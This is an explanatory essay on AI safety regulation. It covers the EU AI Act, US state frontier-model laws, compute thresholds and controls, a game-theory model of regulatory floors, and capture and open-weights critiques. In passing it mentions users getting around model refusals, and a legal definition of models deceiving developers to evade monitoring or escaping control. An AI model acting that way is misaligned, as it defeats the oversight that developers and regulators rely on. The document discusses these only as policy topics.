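# Does AI Safety Regulation Reduce Misuse and the Concentration of Power?

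## What the rules require and which risks they are meant to reduce

AI safety regulation is the laws and other official measures governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for the companies that build the most capable models. The US federal government asks those companies to submit some models for testing before release, and it restricts exports of the advanced chips that AI runs on. Several governments also pay for computers that universities and small firms can use.

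Supporters of AI safety regulation expect it to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Opponents often doubt that it will, and fear that it will leave a powerful technology under the control of a few large companies or the state. Much of this dispute depends on which models a rule covers, what their developers must do, and who can punish developers that don't comply.

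### Misuse and the concentration of power

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases in which a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it, although the same laws often cover both. Four kinds of actor can misuse AI, and they differ in what they can obtain.

A foreign state can train its own models or steal another developer's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and use them for espionage, sabotage or weapons research. A home government can use AI on its own people, for instance to track them through a city's cameras or identify its opponents. Terrorists and criminals usually rent access to a commercial model or download an open-weight one, rather than build their own. Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer supervise or withdraw it. A company may sell a product that is harmful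 by design, or use AI to deceive its customers. A safeguard that stops one of these actors may not stop another. For example, a developer can close a fraudster's account, but this doesn't work against a foreign government that runs the model in its own data centre.

Power concentration means that a few people or organizations hold a growing share of economic, political or military power. A handful of firms could gain such power if most of the economy comes to depend on models that only they can build. A government could gain it if AI makes it much easier to monitor and coerce its citizens or other countries. A few executives or officials could also gain it if they can use machines to do work that once required the cooperation of thousands of employees, soldiers or civil servants, some of whom might have refused.

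Misuse and the concentration of power overlap when a government uses AI to crush dissent, which is misuse and also adds to the government's power. But power can also concentrate without misuse, since a company may end up with most of the market by selling a better product than its rivals.

### How lawmakers count compute

Most of these laws identify the most capable models by the computing power, or compute, used to train them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer when training compute exceeds a set amount, called the compute threshold.

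For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in the text on which it trains. The 6 reflects the work that the computer does for each parameter on each token. To predict the next token it performs one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. To work out how to adjust the parameter, once it has compared the prediction with the real text, it needs about twice as many, so another 4. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is:

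6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that US rules use. A developer training a model of this size would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 42 trillion. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those parameters.

Which computation counts toward a threshold is partly a legal question. New York and Illinois count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an existing model. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk". According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide to the AI Act by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider may argue to the European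 Commission that its model poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission may amend the criteria as the technology develops.

### Four kinds of measure

The most common measure is a legal duty on the developer. A company that has to test a model for dangerous capabilities should find them before its customers do. It can then train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. These steps reduce the uplift a criminal gets from the model, meaning how much better it makes them at a harmful task than other available tools would. A duty to secure the model's weights guards against theft by foreign states. Publication duties add a check on the company, since employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare its conduct with its promises.

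Government review lets officials examine a model before release, as the company's own testers do, but officials may also know classified facts about weapons or hacking. They can ask for better safeguards while the developer still controls the model. In the United States, this review is based on an executive order of June 2026 and is formally voluntary, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

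Export controls require a government licence before listed chips go to certain countries. They target states that no foreign regulator can inspect. With fewer chips, a hostile government can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of those it has.

Subsidies instead give computing power to people who lack it. If universities, small firms and public bodies can train and study large models, the companies that own the biggest data centres make fewer of the important decisions. Funders can also reserve machines for defensive or medical research, though this affects misuse only indirectly. California's Senate Bill 53 combines a subsidy plan with duties on developers. It sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, which the Legislature's analysis of the bill describes as a public cloud platform for "safe and equitable" AI research.

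### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates. It bans some practices and regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk". Makers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have separate duties that apply however their customers use the models.

The bans came first. They have applied since 2 February 2025 and concern manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, sums them up. The compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* lists eight:

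- manipulation by subliminal techniques
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predictive policing
- untargeted scraping of images to build databases
- emotion recognition in the workplace
- biometric categorisation
- real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions

Several of the bans in Chapter II of the Act apply to the police and other public bodies, so this is the part of the Act that deals most directly with misuse by a home government. The Act does not cover military, defence or national-security uses. Companies that break the bans face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

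In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which brought the number of bans to ten. The additions cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for either purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has failed to take reasonable measures against it, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or detecting abuse. A user breaks it only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. The ban on non-consensual sexual images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, but not cartoons.

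The same regulation delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reported. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. They also extended several of the Act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps".

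The start dates of the duties for general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2025, every provider of such a model has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 53*, unless they count as models with systemic risk.

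*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives a broad definition of systemic risk. It is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the model. Providers of these models must notify the Commission. *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies), and protect the model against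 theft and intrusion.

These phrases are general, and a Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show this some other way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

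Under the safety chapter, a company must write a safety framework that sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. It must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The company estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk. Kyrychenko and colleagues read the text as requiring the company to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risk is acceptable. They also read it as requiring the company to review the framework every 12 months, give the AI Office an unredacted copy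 within five business days of confirming it, and give several independent evaluators free access to the model. Companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's page now names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and no Chinese developer of leading models is on the list. The Act still applies to companies that have not signed if they offer their models in the EU.

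For the first year, breaching the duties on general-purpose models carried no penalty. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, the Commission can start by demanding documents, then evaluate the model itself if questions remain, order corrections, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

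### California, New York and Illinois

US rules for the largest models began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in adversarial tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not replaced it with a statute, but three states have laws that use the 10^26 threshold.

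California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. The California State Assembly's analysis calls the bill that followed "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it uses transparency to hold developers accountable. Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its preamble, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too and may then need further legislation.

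New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act close to California's law. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. It also changed the test for a "large" developer from compute to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026.

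| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

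All three laws define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. For example, the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must send the state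 a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the clauses that set fines for breaching these duties mention only large developers. Neither state lets private citizens sue under its law; the state attorney general brings the case.

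The companies must look for "catastrophic risk," which New York and Illinois define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Under this wording, a cyberattack that a human criminal directs with a model's help does not qualify, however large the damage. The definition also excludes help with information that is already public in much the same form, and any lawful activity of the federal government.

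The duty to report incidents is narrower still. In both states, theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

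Neither the state definition nor the four risks named in the EU's Code include concentration of power. The closest provision in the RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement in order to operate in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it in that statement.

The main new requirement in Illinois is an independent third-party audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the state the first to require one. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed, the auditor must see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or take a fee that depends on the findings. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and reports, including the duty to follow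 its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Because the largest developers operate in all three states, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws together a "de facto national compliance standard". In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress put the provisions they share into federal law and then override the state versions. Khan notes that the plan would also require a federal evaluation before a model's release, but the evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

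## The case for overseeing large developers and controlling chips

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, and pointed out that far more people can afford to misuse such a model than to build one. A government that wants to prevent misuse can supervise the few companies that supply these models instead of trying to supervise everyone who could misuse them. It can also control the chips those companies need, which even fewer firms make.

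### Why rules on use are not enough

Most product regulation deals with sale and use. Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulating at those stages is too late for general-purpose models, partly because nobody knows in advance everything a model can do. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more compute, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have appeared suddenly (some researchers dispute how suddenly). Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step. A regulator that oversees only the AI used in places like hospitals and power stations may miss a dangerous ability in an ordinary chatbot.

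Safeguards also fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Often the request looks harmless, since a propagandist and an advertising firm may ask for the same kind of text.

Finally, a model's capabilities can spread beyond the company that first developed them. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also catch up by training their own models. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had built Gopher, which beat it on many tests. A thief could take a model's weights before its release, when rules on sale and use don't yet apply.

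Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that a single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so officials can't realistically find every computer that runs one. A small deployment can also do great harm. For example, someone could use one copy to design a new pathogen and then send the design anywhere.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts test too, and base release decisions on the results. If the tests find no severe risk, the developer would release the model without extra restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, it would release the model but monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months. If the model has both dangerous and safe uses, the developer would check who its customers are and limit how they can modify it. If the developer can't reduce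 a severe risk with enough confidence, it should withhold the model, guard it against theft and consider deleting it.

The EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws now contain much of this. But Anderljung and colleagues discuss a stronger measure, a government licence to release a frontier model and possibly to train one. They compare it with the approval of new drugs and with the special certificate the United States requires before anyone tests an experimental aircraft. They would require licences only for the most dangerous activities, and they say licensing might be too great a burden for the models of 2023.

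### Four properties of compute

These duties work only if the government knows who is training large models. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the four to govern, for four reasons.

Large amounts of compute are *detectable*. In 2023 Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Such clusters need large buildings, cooling and a grid connection, and satellites can photograph most of them. A determined government might still hide one underground, and a photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside are training an AI model or processing payrolls.

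Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer in moments. By contrast, once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, nobody can take it back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

It is also *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, whereas they have no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. The calculation is simple:

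training compute = chips × operations per second × share of top speed achieved × seconds

An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it achieves 30% of this in practice. At that rate, the time a cluster of 20,000 chips would need to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, is:

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 seconds, or about 195 days

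At $5.60 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $520 million. If a company with only this cluster says it trained such a model in a month, a regulator knows something is wrong.

The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*. In 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on machines from ASML, the only company that made equipment for printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics chips used in data centres. New suppliers can't appear quickly, because the ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A few governments can therefore decide which countries get the best chips.

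Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades with inspections, serial numbers and export controls. They admit the comparison fails once a model's weights become public. A country that obtains the design of a nuclear bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, but someone who downloads the weights can skip training, the step that needs the most chips at once.

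### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. The first is *visibility*, or knowing who is building what. Before Executive Order 14110, the US government usually learned about a new model when the public did. Cloud companies could check and report the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Chip makers and resellers could record every transfer of an advanced chip in an international register, which would make smuggling easier to notice. A cloud company can also tell something about a customer's work without reading the data, because computers that serve a chatbot's users constantly exchange data with the internet, while those that train a model mostly read files stored nearby.

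*Allocation* means changing who gets compute, as export controls and subsidies already do. Governments could also favour particular technologies, for instance by paying for AI that finds and repairs software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. More drastically, a reserve could buy most of the world's best chips and release them at a pace the government chooses. Sastry and colleagues note that society rarely trusts officials to set the speed of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether society should.

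*Enforcement* means stopping people who break the rules. A cloud company could refuse a large job until the customer produces an audit. Engineers might also build limits into the chips, so that a chip could connect to only a certain number of others, or would stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence. Several parties might have to sign a large training run electronically before it could start. This hardware is unproven, and Sastry and colleagues call it highly speculative. They disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable.

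Supporters of compute controls do not expect them to keep a capability out of reach forever. Each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance, which also weakens fixed thresholds. The case for the controls is therefore more modest than it first appears, since they only delay access to a capability, and the delay helps only if society uses it to prepare defences.

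### Small firms and private power

Supporters claim these rules leave small firms alone. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a company that can pay for a very large training run can usually also pay for lawyers and safety tests. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would work at the scale of 10^26 operations. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The revenue test in the American state laws further protects small firms.

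Regulating large developers might even benefit small firms. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model can't easily test that model for knowledge of nerve agents. If the law requires the developer to run that test, the start-up can concentrate on its own product. But as training runs grow, more companies cross any fixed threshold for what counts as large, and the compliance costs then fall on firms that the rule was meant to spare.

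Supporters also argue that regulation would limit private power. AI companies already decide which capabilities to release and to whom, and voters have no say. Anderljung and colleagues see moving power from companies to governments, which answer to the public, as an important purpose of regulation. Reporting duties, outside testers and protection for whistleblowers would let officials and the public see decisions that a company now makes in private. Anderljung and colleagues also want governments to act against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk models, so they don't expect safety rules alone to keep the market open.

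How convincing this argument is depends on who already holds power. Sastry and colleagues report that private industry owns most AI compute, and that most major developers either belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google or have partnerships with them. They also say that control over computation is fairly widely distributed, which is true if one counts every laptop and office server. The argument therefore works only as long as the rules stay confined to the largest users. Overseeing a few giant data centres takes power from companies that have a lot of it, but extending that oversight to ordinary computers would take power from everyone.

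Both papers have co-authors who worked at OpenAI, and Anderljung and colleagues also included employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The rules would cover all three companies. These ties don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to take the danger of regulatory capture seriously, as both papers do.

### Risks that the supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over compute to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Some dangers come directly from the measures they describe. A register of who owns which chips would attract spies, and an official who leaves the regulator for a company could take its rivals' secrets along. Hackers or a government could misuse a switch that turns chips off remotely. Requiring several signatures for a training run stops any one party from acting recklessly, but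 it gives each signatory a veto over technical progress. An international laboratory that did the most advanced work on everyone's behalf might, in the worst case, fall under the control of an oppressive government.

Anderljung and colleagues add that a licensing system could centralise power in the companies that hold licences. They also worry that corrupt or authoritarian governments would abuse their authority over models. Regulators may depend on the companies for expertise and come to share their views. To guard against this regulatory capture, they suggest hiring independent experts, consulting many groups, moving officials between posts and making them wait before working for a company they regulated.

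Sastry and colleagues propose five limits on any control of compute:

- It should leave out consumer hardware, small-scale AI and chips that have nothing to do with AI.
- It should collect as little private information as possible. With the right technology, a regulator might learn only whether a computation followed the rules.
- It should restrict people in advance only where the possible harm is so great that nobody could pay for it afterwards. For lesser harms, fines and lawsuits are enough.
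- Officials should review the thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- The law should say what information regulators may demand and from whom, and provide for court review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

The first of these limits may be the hardest to keep. Sastry and colleagues accept that developers might one day train large models on linked gaming chips. In that case, they would have governments rely more on other tools. But a government that already has a system for tracking chips may prefer to extend it. The last limit is to put safeguards in statute where possible, and Congress has written none for the current American review of models before release. Some people would nevertheless go much further and use chip controls to enforce an international ban on the most dangerous training.

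### Regulating the developer, the specialist or both

Many companies adapt large models trained by others, for example to answer medical questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how regulating only these companies can backfire, even though they know how people will use the product.

In the model a general developer, G, first builds the technology and brings its safety to a level β0. A specialist, D, then raises it to β1. Customers pay more for a safer product, so total revenue is rβ1. G receives a share δ of it and D gets the rest. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount:

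G earns δrβ1 − c0β0²

D earns (1−δ)rβ1 − c1(β1−β0)²

Here c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety work is for each company. Cost rises with the square of the amount of safety work, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The regulator can set a floor, which is the minimum level of safety a company must reach. A company that would lose money can withdraw, and then neither company earns anything.

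Suppose G and D split revenue equally (δ = 0.5), with r = 2 and c0 = c1 = 1. G then earns β1 − β0², and D earns β1 − (β1−β0)².

D moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. If D adds an amount x of safety, its revenue rises by x and its costs rise by x², so its profit is greatest at x = 0.5. G anticipates this and expects final safety to be β0 + 0.5. Its profit is therefore β0 + 0.5 − β0², which is also greatest at β0 = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

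Now the regulator requires D to reach 0.9, which is below the product's existing safety level of 1.0. Final safety falls to 0.9, because G knows that D must reach that level even if G does nothing. G therefore invests nothing and earns 0.9. D has to do all the work at a cost of 0.81, which leaves it 0.09, enough to stay in business.

A floor of 0.6 on G prevents this. G does the minimum, D adds its usual 0.5, and final safety rises to 1.1. D's floor of 0.9 no longer has any effect, so G's floor alone would give the same result. G earns 0.74, slightly less than without rules.

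If the regulator also raises D's floor to 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. Both companies are better off than without rules, and the product is safer.

| Floor on G | Floor on D | G's level, β0 | Final safety, β1 | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

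The companies can't reach the last row through a promise alone, because once G has done its 0.6, D earns 0.85 by adding only 0.5, against 0.84 if it keeps its word. G expects this and holds back. A law would stop D from adding less than it promised, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies publicly ask for regulation. But with these numbers, the companies would oppose any floors stricter than 1.5 on G and 3.0 on D, which would bring both back to 0.75.

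Here, floors on D between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one doesn't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on D reduces safety for every fixed split of revenue that gives both companies a share. In their simulations, the range of harmful floors is wider when G takes a larger share. A weak rule aimed only at specialists can therefore reduce safety and move money from a specialist to the company that supplies it.

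The example fixes δ, but in the original model the companies bargain over their shares after the regulator announces the floors and before anyone invests. A specialist facing a profit of 0.09 would surely ask for more than half. Laufer and colleagues prove that safety can still fall when the companies choose the split that maximises their joint earnings, and their simulations indicate the same for other common ways of bargaining. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors on the specialist still backfired in some of them, and only floors on both companies achieved the best combinations of earnings.

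The model leaves out much of what matters for misuse and power. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale and enforce its floors perfectly. It includes no criminals and no theft of weights. G has no rivals and no new developer can enter the market, so the model can't show whether the cost of a floor keeps small developers out. Most importantly, the model assumes that customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that gives correct medical advice, but it gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a weapon. If customers paid nothing for such safeguards, G would not invest in them without a rule, and a floor on D could not make it invest less. The backfiring result is therefore more persuasive for the quality of ordinary products than for protection against terrorists.

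## The case that such rules concentrate power

Anderljung and colleagues hoped that licences and safety standards would bring AI companies under public control. Some critics expect the opposite, because the largest companies can meet such rules most easily and have the best chance of shaping them. Others worry more about the officials who would run the system. These arguments are separate, because a rule can protect big companies without giving officials much say, or give officials great power over every company.

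### Why rules might favour the largest companies

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, is a direct reply to Anderljung and colleagues. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer, since nobody can build a computer that is useless for sending blackmail threats. He argues that if the law makes a developer ensure that its model is safe, the developer can't hand over the model itself and can only sell a restricted service, such as a chatbot that refuses some requests.

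The developer's own staff still have the full model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its internal workings and run it without the refusals. They can also use it to build its successor, which widens their lead over everyone else. If a newcomer needs a licence to train a model as good as the leaders', the board that grants licences decides who may compete. Howard thinks such a board might become the most powerful group in the world.

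With the familiar worry about lobbying added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. (Empirical)
2. Officials depend on large developers for expertise, and those companies use this to shape the rules in their own favour. (Empirical)
3. Nobody can control what people do with an open-weight model, so a rule that demands such control amounts to a ban on releasing one. (Empirical in its first half)
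4. Outsiders rely on open-weight models to compete with the largest developers and to inspect advanced AI. (Empirical)
5. Therefore, rules that make developers answer for the safety of their models leave advanced AI in fewer hands.

Someone could accept all this and still want the rules if they prevented enough misuse. Howard rejects them because he also judges that a very large gap in power is the greater danger. He writes that such gaps have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

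The argument applies best to licences and to duties to guarantee safety. The American state laws impose neither, and they exempt smaller companies from most of their requirements. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to imposing such measures, if Kyrychenko and colleagues are right that it requires a company to hold a model back until its risks are acceptable.

Howard also predicts that controls would fail, because thieves could copy the weights and any of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies could afford the $100 million or so that GPT-4 may have cost to train. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of concentration, since 2,000 companies is a large group. Training has since become much more expensive. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. That cost makes concentration more likely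 with or without safety laws.

Regulation also did not cause Konwinski's main example of private power. In June 2026, Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could quietly weaken its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. The company then reversed the policy. No law had required it, and a law requiring companies to disclose such practices would have made it public sooner.

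### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture in 1971, held that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Lawmakers who don't understand a technology turn to the companies that do, and those companies recommend their own internal practices as the standard. Rivals with less money or a different technical design then struggle to comply. Capture often grows out of ordinary contact between officials and the firms they oversee, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so it doesn't require bribery.

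The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI safety campaigners. The theory is named after the American Baptists who campaigned against Sunday alcohol sales and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. In R Street's version, safety advocates are the Baptists, who sincerely want rules that somebody else will profit from.

But companies can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy in 13. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and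 found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture. Press reports and expert opinion can't show how far lobbying changed any particular law. Still, if companies mostly lobby for weaker rules, repealing the rules would give them what they want.

Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Ball also expects pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby against it. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional review whatever a model produces in their field. If these groups captured the regulator, they would slow AI down without helping its largest developers.

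### The threat to open-weight models

Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, whereas the owner of a closed model controls every copy. A requirement to certify a model as safe is therefore easy for closed developers to meet and impossible for open ones. *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, raised this objection to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

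*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes open-weight models as the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Start-ups that can't afford those companies' prices build legal and coding products on open models, many of which are Chinese. Lambert and Xu compare open models with Linux, the free operating system that ended Microsoft's dominance of server software. They add that open models are easier to repair because more engineers can look for faults.

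*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns about relying on a few models. If thousands of products use the same model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

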